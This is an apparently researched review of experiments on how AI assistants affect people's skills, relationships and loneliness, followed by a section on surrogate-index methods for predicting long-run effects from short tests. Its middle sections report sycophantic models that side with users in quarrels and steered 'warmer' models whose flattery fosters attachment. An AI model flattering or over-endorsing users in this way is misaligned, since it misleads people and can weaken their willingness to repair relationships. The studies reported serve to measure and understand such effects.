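Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, taught 2,238 people five principles of good professional writing, then had some of them practice by rewriting a cover letter. One group used an AI tool that instantly revised the text according to the principles. They typed about a quarter as much as those who practiced alone, and reported less effort. Yet when everyone wrote a new letter without AI, the AI group's letters were better by 0.38 standard deviations, and the advantage was just as large a day later.

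That number overstates the practical gain. Graders scored how well the letters followed the five principles, which the tool was built to apply. When other people compared pairs of letters and chose whom to interview, they chose writers from the AI group 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practiced alone.

In a later experiment by the same team, people who only read a letter that the tool had revised improved as much as those who practiced with the tool. A good example can evidently teach people even when they do little work themselves, so a designer cannot judge a tool only by how much effort it saves.

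Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool. On a supervised five-question test without AI, the students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher, or 0.27 standard deviations. That gain would move an average student to about the 61st percentile, but it amounts to a third of a question. A week later, the advantage was 5.1 points.

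The best results came from a trial by Kumar and colleagues, which Fan summarizes. The 968 participants practiced responding with empathy while an AI model evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the skills measured.

Two trials lasted much longer than these. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy's practice software with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. The tutor coached students without giving answers, but they seldom used it. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as they do with the same software and no tutor.

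In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high with direct instructions as with only prompts to reflect, and a mixture of the two did best. Beginners often did nothing with the reflective prompts, so an assistant can also leave too much of the thinking to the learner. However, whether students revise their work doesn't show what they can do alone.

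### Why the results differ

The most popular explanation is that people who use AI learn only when they do the thinking themselves. Several trials fit this pattern. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, those who asked for explanations or worked from concepts averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who relied on AI to write or fix their code averaged under 40%. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes report that gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

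However, the people in these trials chose for themselves how to use AI, so the pattern is only a correlation. Those who ask for explanations may be more motivated or more able to begin with. Liu and colleagues' second experiment gives a reason to take this seriously:

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
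| Not at all | 37 | 89% |
| Control group, with no assistant | 277 | 77% |

People who never used the assistant did much better than the control group, though neither group had help from AI. Those who ignored the assistant were probably already better at fractions or more determined, a difference the short test at the start did not detect. If so, some of the gap between answer-seekers and hint-seekers may also come from differences that existed before the study.

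Randomly assigning the kind of help avoids this problem, but by Fan's count only three of the trials in the review did so. In one of them, the Turkish trial, the hints came with correct solutions. None of the trials randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did, which is harder to control because a student can read hints passively or check a complete answer carefully.

The results also depend on what people do without AI. In Lira and colleagues' study, participants who practiced alone got no feedback and wrote no better afterwards than those who did not practice. An example from the AI tool therefore only had to help a little to be better than practicing alone. Liu and colleagues showed everyone the correct solution after a mistake, so people without the assistant were still learning from their errors.

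The effect on skill also depends on which part of the task AI takes over. Contractor and Reyes's students spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching, which was good preparation for a test of facts and concepts. Shen and Tamkin's programmers let AI deal with errors, then had to find errors themselves in a quiz. A designer should therefore work out which part of a task builds the ability a person wants. If Ruth wants to speak Finnish, an assistant can safely format her vocabulary lists, but it should not compose her side of a conversation.

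Other explanations have less support. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant differences in the effect by type of learning task, AI platform, model version or length of use. The studies it combined may have been too few or too varied to reveal any.

### Would user ratings have shown the harm?

Training on ratings would be most dangerous if people preferred the assistant that taught them less. In several trials, participants answered questions about their experience, so their answers can be compared with their test results.

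| Trial | What people with AI reported | How they did without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, GPT Base | They had learned as much as other students | 17% worse |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | They had done better than they really had | About the same |
| Shen and Tamkin | They had learned less than the other group reported, though enjoyment was high in both | Worse |
| Lira and colleagues | They had learned about as much as people who practiced alone | Better |
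| Contractor and Reyes | 88% found AI helpful, and enjoyment was 13% higher than without it | Better |

None of these results shows people preferring the more harmful of two assistants. If anything, the Turkish students' opinions of their own performance favored the hint-giving version. But the students who used GPT Base did not notice that they had fallen behind, so a company relying on their reports would have missed the harm. The answers also depend on what people are asked. Programmers with AI correctly reported learning less, but asking them about enjoyment would have revealed little.

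These questions were also about learning, which people may judge differently from an ordinary chat. Someone who wants to finish homework before dinner might well give a thumbs up to the version that gives answers and a thumbs down to the one that gives hints. A company could check this by adding its usual rating buttons to a trial that randomly assigns each person one of the two versions, then comparing the ratings with a later test of ability. Without such a trial, the claim that ratings favor the version that teaches less is plausible but unproven for skills.

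### Fifteen minutes and six years

Most of these studies are very short compared with the time it takes to learn a language or write a book.

| Trial | Time spent on the task | Last test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lira and colleagues | About 4 minutes of practice | One day later |
| Liu and colleagues | About 15 minutes, including the test | Immediately |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 minutes | Immediately |
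| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | One week later |
| Bastani, Sungu and colleagues | Part of four 90-minute sessions | In the same session |

The longest delay before testing in the trials Fan reviews is 45 days. In that experiment, by André Barcaui, 120 students learned material with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test. If Ruth takes six years to finish her book, 45 days is about 2% of that time. The Tennessee trial lasted much longer, but its students seldom used the tutor, so we can't use it to judge the effects of heavy use.

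Small losses might build up over years as people come to rely on AI, or they might disappear as people learn to use it better. Multiplying the result of a 15-minute session by the number of sessions in a year would not show which of these happens.

Observational studies cover longer periods. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of data from ALEKS, a math program that millions of students use. They compared word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are not. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. On supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students used to get a question right, about 64% would after such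 a drop. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were using AI.

This is good evidence that AI has affected learning, because a change in students or teaching would be unlikely to produce opposite results in supervised and unsupervised tests. It is less certain than evidence from a randomized trial, since the researchers could not see who used AI. The estimate for supervised tests is also imprecise, with a plausible range of a 2% to 44% fall in the odds.

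PPC Land reported on a study of Chinese pupils, some of whom had used generative AI for two years. On high school and university entrance exams, users scored about 5% to 6% lower than non-users after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and other differences. On county-wide exams, the estimated loss was 1.3 standard deviations, nearly twice the programmers' deficit. The pupils chose whether to use AI, and those whose work was already slipping may have been more likely to start, which is a reason for some caution about such a large estimate.

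### Finishing a project

With a book or a business, people care about finishing the work as well as gaining skill. AI helps people finish short tasks. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, all 26 programmers with AI completed the second program in time, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. In the last pilot, 90% of people with AI and 60% of those without it finished both tasks. Liu and colleagues' participants also skipped fewer problems while they had the assistant.

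Each of these tasks took less than an hour, and the experiments on AI-assisted goals followed people for only two weeks. These studies therefore do not show whether someone with an assistant is more likely to finish a book in three years. An assistant might help an author get past a chapter where they would otherwise have given up. It might also make the author less attached to the book, much as people were less committed to goals that AI had written for them.

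A trial could test this by recruiting people who have just started a long project and randomly assigning them to different assistants. For example, 2,000 people might each begin writing a local history. Half would get an assistant that drafts chapters on request, and half would get one that asks questions and comments on their drafts.

| After three years | Assistant that drafts | Assistant that comments |
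|---|---|---|
| Started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Finished | 450 | 300 |
| Finished and wrote most of it themselves | 90 | 270 |

More people finish a book with the drafting assistant, but the commenting assistant leads to more books that people wrote themselves. The company has to count everyone who started, including people who stopped using the assistant. If it surveyed only those who finished, it would miss the 550 and 700 people who did not, and the two groups of finishers would no longer be comparable.

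How much of a finished book is its author's achievement depends on what the assistant did. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that achievement is part of what makes work meaningful and that automation can open an "achievement gap," in which the work succeeds but people have contributed too little to claim the success as their own. They present it as the reverse of the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame. If Ruth works out from the archives why her port declined and the assistant corrects her grammar, the history is still her achievement. Her claim is much weaker if the assistant finds the explanation and she approves it, even if she types every word. But historians have always relied on archivists and editors, so accepting help does not by itself cancel an achievement. Ruth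 may also care more about the port having a history than about writing all of it herself. A finished book with less of her work in it could then be better for her than an abandoned manuscript.

After each chapter, someone could ask Ruth, without the assistant present, to explain the argument and say what evidence would change her mind. Her answers would show whether she had worked out the argument herself, which a record of who drafted the chapter would not. The company would then not have to wait six years to learn whether she was still doing the thinking.

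## Testing the effect on relationships

A company can test Ruth's Finnish by taking the assistant away for ten minutes, but that wouldn't work for her friendship, which also depends on what the friend does. To test the effect on relationships, the company has to track over time how talking to the assistant feels to a person, whether they want more of it, and what happens to their ties with other people.

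Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the desire to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but someone can keep wanting to gamble long after it has stopped being fun. Ratings mostly record liking and return visits mostly record wanting, but neither shows the effect on a person's relationships, such as whether they still call their friends.

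### Four weeks with warmer and colder models

The most detailed evidence on liking and wanting comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations to change its behavior. Adding it made the model seek a relationship with the user. The model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and took a personal interest in the user. Subtracting the vector made the model formal and impersonal. They used five strengths, from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

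In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each got one of the five versions at random. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their personal lives or about UK policy. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and completed a survey about a month later.

At first, people rated the two warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the two colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19.

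Signs of attachment grew over the same month. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Users of the warmer versions averaged 6 points higher, and the difference widened over time. At the end of the month, they were also 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But participants felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed, and the decline was faster with the warmer versions.

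Kirk and colleagues then looked at individuals. About 45% of participants came to like and want the model more, as happens in many good friendships. Another 23% wanted it more but liked it less. The researchers estimate that one extra person falls into this second group for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 if the warmer version also discusses personal matters instead of politics.

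These figures are based on sadness reported on a questionnaire, which was the measure of wanting, so they are not rates of addiction. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the model. The only behavioral check came at the end, when participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in the trial with a single conversation, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials.

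The warmer versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health, based on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and contact with friends and family. Compared with the colder versions, the effect was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, and the estimates were precise enough to make an effect much above 0.1 unlikely. This is evidence against both large harms and large benefits, at least within a month and for the average adult.

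The trial cannot separate warmth from flattery. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial used. People were most attached to the version at +0.5, and the warmest version put some of them off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28.

### What the first rating would have taught a model

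Companies usually collect preference data from single conversations, where warmth has its largest advantage. The table shows what a company would have rewarded by training on each measurement from the trial.

| Measurement | Warmer versions compared with colder ones | What training would reward |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, first conversation | 11 points higher | Warmth, strongly |
| Engagement, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher | Warmth, weakly |
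| Helpfulness, average over the month | No clear difference | Neither |
| Interest in future AI companionship | 6 points higher | Warmth |
| Emotional and social health after a month | No clear difference | Neither |

The warmer version scores higher on engagement in both the first and the twentieth conversation, but the first rating overstates its advantage. This matters when warmth makes something else worse. Suppose the warmer version scores 6 points lower on clarity, and the company values clarity and engagement equally. Based on the first conversation, the warmer version is 5 points better overall, but by the twentieth it is 2 points worse.

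Waiting for the twentieth rating would correct that mistake, which is a horizon problem. It would not fix the content problem, because a later rating of engagement still doesn't measure users' friendships. Switching to a measure of wanting, such as retention, could make matters worse. Users who return every day because they miss the model raise retention as much as users who return because it helps.

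### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested what happens when a model takes the user's side, as Ruth's assistant could over the forgotten birthday. They ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that did one or the other.

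People who got the endorsement were less willing to apologize or put things right, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. The 10% drop was about half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote letters to the other person, half of those who had received endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received criticism.

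Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the real disputes, they were also 13% more willing to return to the model that had endorsed them. This trial comes close to showing that people prefer the more harmful of two assistants, which the trials of skill had not shown. Whether it shows harm depends on who was right. In the real disputes, the model had only one side's account, and some of those participants may not have owed anyone an apology.

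Another difficulty is that Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, so the gap might exist partly because criticism made people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. The researchers had considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes an additional study of 1,099 people that compared sycophantic and neutral models. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic model did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral model.

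If neutral replies sound like agreement, removing the flattery from Ruth's assistant will not be enough. The assistant may also have to bring up her friend's point of view. The endorsing replies in Cheng's experiments were less likely to do this kind of perspective-taking. According to Stanford (2026), the same team made a model more critical just by having it begin its answer with "wait a minute".

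None of these experiments checked whether anyone later apologized, or whether the friendship survived.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim's team ran five main studies with 3,075 people in total. The longest randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic model, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with a model had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be about to do something unwise, so that uncritical agreement could do harm.

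Users of the sycophantic model finished less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference of 0.20 standard deviations is enough to move an average person to about the 42nd percentile. They spent as much time with other people as before, so a company that counted only calls and visits would have missed the change.

Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic model changed the standard people used. With the neutral model, participants felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic model, the gap was 0.13 points. Participants in this group felt no less understood by other people than the neutral group did, but they felt more understood by the AI. They had also become almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

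In a separate study of 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic model led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt less need to discuss the problem with that person (by 0.26 standard deviations).

The satisfaction result warrants some caution. The researchers had planned to examine satisfaction, but not as a main outcome, and two of the main outcomes, feeling understood by other people and intellectual humility, showed no clear effect. The result also comes from a comparison of two AI models, so it does not show whether people would have been more satisfied using neither.

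Giving users a choice of styles may not prevent the problem. When 500 people tried all three models without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Advice that people follow

An assistant can influence a relationship without flattering anyone, because people act on its suggestions. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

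By the follow-up, 75.6% of people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. They followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Immediately after the conversation, their combined well-being score was slightly lower than the hobby group's, by 0.09. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

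People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed advice may already have been more ready to change something.

Two or three weeks may also be too soon to measure the effect on relationships. If the model persuaded Ruth to have a difficult talk with her friend, she might have a worse fortnight but be better off over the next decade. The trial is stronger evidence that assistants influence what people do than that their relationship advice has no value.

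### A month of daily chats

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI on whether the form of a chatbot affects loneliness. The researchers had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

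Across all groups, loneliness fell by about 0.02 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and socializing fell by about 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show that chatbots caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The comparisons between groups are more informative, but the effects were tiny. Voice users ended 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is a problem because the expressive voice led people to talk for 6.2 minutes a day instead of 4.4, and adjusting for time removes any effect the voice had by keeping people talking.

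People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more by the end of the trial. This is the trial's most worrying result, but the researchers did not control how long anyone talked, so longer use may not have been the cause. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could still have made someone lonelier and led them to use the chatbot more.

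### When a companion helps

For people who have nobody to call, a chatbot that listens may be much better than an evening alone, and several trials have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a seven-day experiment in which people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on most days were less lonely than a comparison group. Loneliness also fell in the comparison group over the week, so the chatbot caused only part of the decline. The analysis left out people who missed a day, and the chatbot may have helped them least.

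*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another, students assigned a wellness companion for six weeks reported better emotional and general well-being than students without one. But in a third, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen peer. The peers had met briefly in person beforehand, which may explain some of the difference. A peer can also introduce someone to other people.

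An evening's relief could leave a person just as lonely the next day, or it could give an anxious person enough confidence to see somebody. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that rehearsing a difficult conversation with AI raises people's confidence in the real one, and suggest that this may particularly help people who are anxious or who face stigma for seeking care. Ruth could rehearse the call to her friend, with the assistant playing the friend and raising the objections she fears. To test whether this works, a company would need to know whether she made the call and how it went for her and her friend.

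The people companions help most may also be most at risk. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reports that companions can comfort isolated people, but heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact, especially among people with little support. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. If an assistant harmed 2% of users by half a standard deviation and left the rest unaffected, the average would change by 0.01 standard deviations, which none of these trials could detect. A company should therefore recruit enough isolated and heavy users to analyze them separately.

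### Taking the assistant away

Most of these trials gave people a chatbot or changed a chatbot's behavior. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants, one group for fourteen days and the other for one day.

The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, had more in-person contact, by 0.18, and felt better supported. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result is not about AI companions. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked the AI. Ruth might ask her partner's mother for a Finnish word, and the question could turn into a conversation.

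Participants' emotional state did not change detectably, so a company that collected only mood reports would have found no effect. Zhao and colleagues found one because they also asked participants daily about their social contact. The difference in daily interactions between the groups grew over the two weeks.

Two weeks after the trial, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. This later figure is less reliable because 76% of that group answered the final survey, but only 66% of the other group did. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for fourteen days may have made a special effort to see people, or may have expected to feel better.

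*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had the longest follow-up, about a year. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again. At the second survey, people whose use was more intensive or personal spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The study did not use random assignment, and 63% of the original group did not return. The second survey also measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so any of them could have changed first. For example, a person may turn to a chatbot after losing touch with friends.

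### From four weeks to twenty years

Trials that last a few weeks can show that a design changes how people feel, what they intend to do and how often they see others. They can also rule out large effects over that time. But four weeks is about 0.4% of a twenty-year friendship, and effects can change even within a month. In Zhao's trial, people who had gone without AI did not feel more competent and independent than the comparison group on the last day, but they did two weeks later.

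Friendships also depend on rare events, such as a serious quarrel or an illness. Suppose pairs of friends have one serious quarrel every two years, and an assistant reduces the share they repair from 70% to 65%. To detect that drop reliably, researchers would need to observe about 1,400 quarrels in each group. That would take around 36,000 people per group in a four-week trial, but fewer than 1,000 in a three-year trial.

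Self-reports also cover only one side of a friendship, so a better study would ask the friends too. It could borrow from Zhao's by recruiting people who already use assistants. Few would give them up for three years, so the researchers could randomly assign different versions instead, such as one that answers personal questions directly and one that also encourages people to talk to someone they know. They would then record:

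- ratings of the assistant, for liking, and how often people open it when nobody is paying them to, for wanting
- who participants spent time with, using phone prompts for one week in every three months
- what happened after each serious quarrel, according to both people, a month later
- whom participants would call in an emergency, and whether those people say they would come

At the start, each participant would name a few people who matter to them and invite those people to take part. The researchers should get the friends' agreement then, because a friend who has drifted away after two years is unlikely to answer a first request.

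## Predicting long-run effects from short experiments

A company might run one three-year trial on friendship, but it can't run one for every change to its product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) estimates that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Companies therefore have to make decisions by predicting long-run effects from early results.

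### How a surrogate index works

A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, as tumor size stands in for survival in some cancer trials. The surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Surrogate Index*, combines several surrogates into one prediction. It needs two sets of data. The new experiment supplies early measurements but has no long-run outcome yet. Past records supply both for an earlier group of people, even if nobody noted which version of the product each of them used. The calculation has four steps:

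1. In the past records, fit a formula that predicts the long-run outcome from the early measurements.
2. In the new experiment, randomly assign people to the old or new version and take the same early measurements.
3. Use the formula to predict each person's long-run outcome.
4. Subtract the average prediction for the old version from the average for the new one.

Suppose a language app wants to know how a new version will affect the number of minutes people can converse unaided after three years. In an invented example, its records from past learners give this formula:

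minutes = 1 + 0.02 × words recalled at week six + 0.5 × days practiced that week

The new version raises recall by 30 words but lowers practice by 0.4 days. Its predicted effect is 0.02 × 30 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 more minutes of conversation. Without the formula, a manager would have to guess whether the extra words were worth the lost practice.

### Three assumptions

T is the version a person gets, S is the early measurements, Y is the long-run outcome, and X is what the company knew about the person beforehand. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of," and the bar | means "among people who are alike in."

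- **Unconfoundedness:** T ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) | X. Here 0 and 1 mark the results a person would have with the old and new versions. Who gets which version must have nothing to do with how they would have done under either. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy:** T ⊥ Y | S, X. Once the company knows someone's early measurements, knowing which version they used must add nothing to the prediction.
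- **Comparability:** P ⊥ Y | S, X, where P marks whether a person is in the past records or the new experiment. The same early results must lead to the same later ones in both groups.

Surrogacy fails if the new version of the app arranges a weekly call with a Finnish speaker, and the calls build confidence that word recall and practice days don't measure. Comparability fails if the past learners studied before translation earpieces were common, and learners with the same scores now give up sooner.

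The company cannot use its two data sets to detect the first failure, an effect that bypasses the early measurements. As Hung and Chen (2026) explain in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, neither set records both the version and the long-run outcome for the same person.

Athey and colleagues derive how large the resulting error is. In the simplest case, where the new version adds the same amount d to everyone's outcome by a route the surrogates miss, the index is wrong by

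d × average of [r(S) × (1 − r(S))] / [r × (1 − r)]

Here r is the share of people who got the new version, and r(S) is that share among people with early results S. If the new version barely changes the early results, r(S) is close to r for every S, the fraction is close to 1, and the index misses nearly all of d. This is the usual situation, because most product experiments move their metrics only slightly.

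The method did well in a demanding test. In the late 1980s, a trial in Riverside, California, offered randomly chosen welfare recipients help finding work. The program raised their average quarterly employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to predict this result without using it, by fitting a formula to data on 13,725 people in three other parts of California.

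| Method | Estimated effect on employment |
|---|---|
| Actual nine-year average | 6.4 points |
| Surrogate index, first six quarters | 6.1 points |
| Raw effect over the first six quarters | 11.7 points |
| Surrogate index, first quarter only | 1.1 points |

The raw early effect was nearly twice the true long-run effect because the program's advantage faded. The index accounted for this fading only once it had more than a year of data. The early measurements also included employment, the outcome being predicted, and the nine-year average included the first six quarters. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same early data were compatible with effects ranging from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough because they already had nine years of data to check against.

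### The surrogate paradox

An early measurement can also move in the opposite direction from the long-run outcome. Suppose a streaming service redesigns its home page. Settled subscribers watch more and stay subscribed at the same rate, while those who were already thinking of leaving watch a little less, and more of them cancel.

| | Settled users (80%) | Wavering users (20%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
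| Change in daily viewing | +10 minutes | −5 minutes | +7 minutes |
| Retention with the old page | 99% | 60% | 91.2% |
| Retention with the new page | 99% | 55% | 90.2% |

This is a surrogate paradox. Viewing time rises, and people who watch more are generally more likely to stay, yet retention falls.

A surrogate index based on viewing time would be badly wrong here. If settled users previously watched 60 minutes a day and wavering users watched 20, past records would show retention rising by 39 points over that 40-minute difference, or about 0.98 points per minute. The index would therefore predict that 7 extra minutes raise retention by 6.8 points, when the redesign actually lowers it by 1 point.

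The mistake comes from treating a difference between people as the effect of a change. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives free time as an example. People with more free time watch more and are more likely to keep their subscriptions, but a home page that gets someone to watch more doesn't give them more free time. Sigerson and colleagues cite a real case, a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, in which predictions from ordinary usage data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

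One remedy is to examine groups of users separately. *PROXIMA* (2026) does this by looking for the segments in which a proxy fails. The streaming service would then see that the people most likely to leave were watching less, but only if it could identify those people in advance.

Another remedy is to learn from past experiments instead of past users. If earlier changes that raised viewing also raised retention, random assignment rules out free time as the explanation. But comparing many small experiments introduces another error. A test group that happens to contain more enthusiasts will show both higher viewing and higher retention, even if the change did nothing. Bibaut and colleagues avoid this by splitting each experiment's users at random, then comparing the early result in one part with the late result in another, so that the same chance imbalance can't affect both.

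Even this would not fully solve the streaming example. Losing a minute lowers retention by a point among wavering users, while gaining a minute does not raise it among settled users. A rate for converting minutes into retention, learned from past experiments, works only if the new change affects the two groups in proportions similar to those in the past experiments.

### How often effects change direction

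Industry experience suggests that such reversals are rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (August 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Its standard problem was to predict, from seven days of data, how a change in ranking would affect the number of daily users six months later. Most participants did not regard reversals as a common problem, and they thought published work exaggerated them because reversals make interesting papers. Microsoft researchers had looked for an experiment in which a clear effect later became a clear effect in the opposite direction, and found none.

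The largest comparison of predicted and measured effects comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of data on 1,098 new versions of the service's personalization software to predict each version's average effect over 63 days. The predicted and measured effects led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time on whether the version was better, worse or not clearly different.

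For comparison, a rule that always answered "no clear difference" would have agreed with about 79% of the two-month results. The index would have launched 65% of the versions that had a clear benefit at two months, and 79% of the versions it would have launched had such a benefit. It would not have launched any version that proved clearly harmful. The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so more than a fifth of the outcome was already known.

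Missing a third of the good versions may be acceptable to a company. The Netflix researchers calculate that it could make up the loss by running 53% more tests, and two-week tests leave room for far more than that. This reasoning works for viewing hours because gains from different tests add up. It works less well for harm to individuals, because better recommendations for one person don't make up for another person's lost friendship.

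Good decisions also don't show that an index's assumptions are true. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to study how to predict results at day 55 from the first 20 days. A statistical test that assumed linear relationships rejected the combination of surrogacy and comparability, because treatment effects followed a different trend over time from the outcomes themselves. The paper proposes predicting a new experiment's effect from the past experiments with the most similar early effects.

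The size of an effect can change greatly even when its direction does not. Sigerson and colleagues report that a notification badge at Pinterest first raised daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. In the Pandora experiment, some effects after a year were more than double those at two months.

### Three reversals

The workshop named a few kinds of change that are more likely to lead to reversals, including changes to content quality. Three of its examples are especially relevant to people who build feeds.

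| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent some users only the notifications most relevant to them | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook gave some users a feed with fewer quality checks in its ranking | After a month, activity was up on most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed | After two years, activity was lower |
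| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and passed the comparison group's |

In the second case, most of the early increase came from turning off the parts of the formula that demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with ads, so a company that judged the results after a month would have concluded that clickbait was good for business.

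The workshop got the details secondhand, from a company blog, leaked documents and books, so outsiders can't check the analysis. But the timing matters for the Netflix result, because the later measurements came at three months, one year and two years, and a comparison that stopped at day 63 could have missed all three reversals.

All three also involve a choice between what attracts people now and what serves them better. Reversals may be rare across all experiments, most of which test small changes, and still be fairly common among changes that involve this choice. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether this is true. Sigerson and colleagues say there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time.

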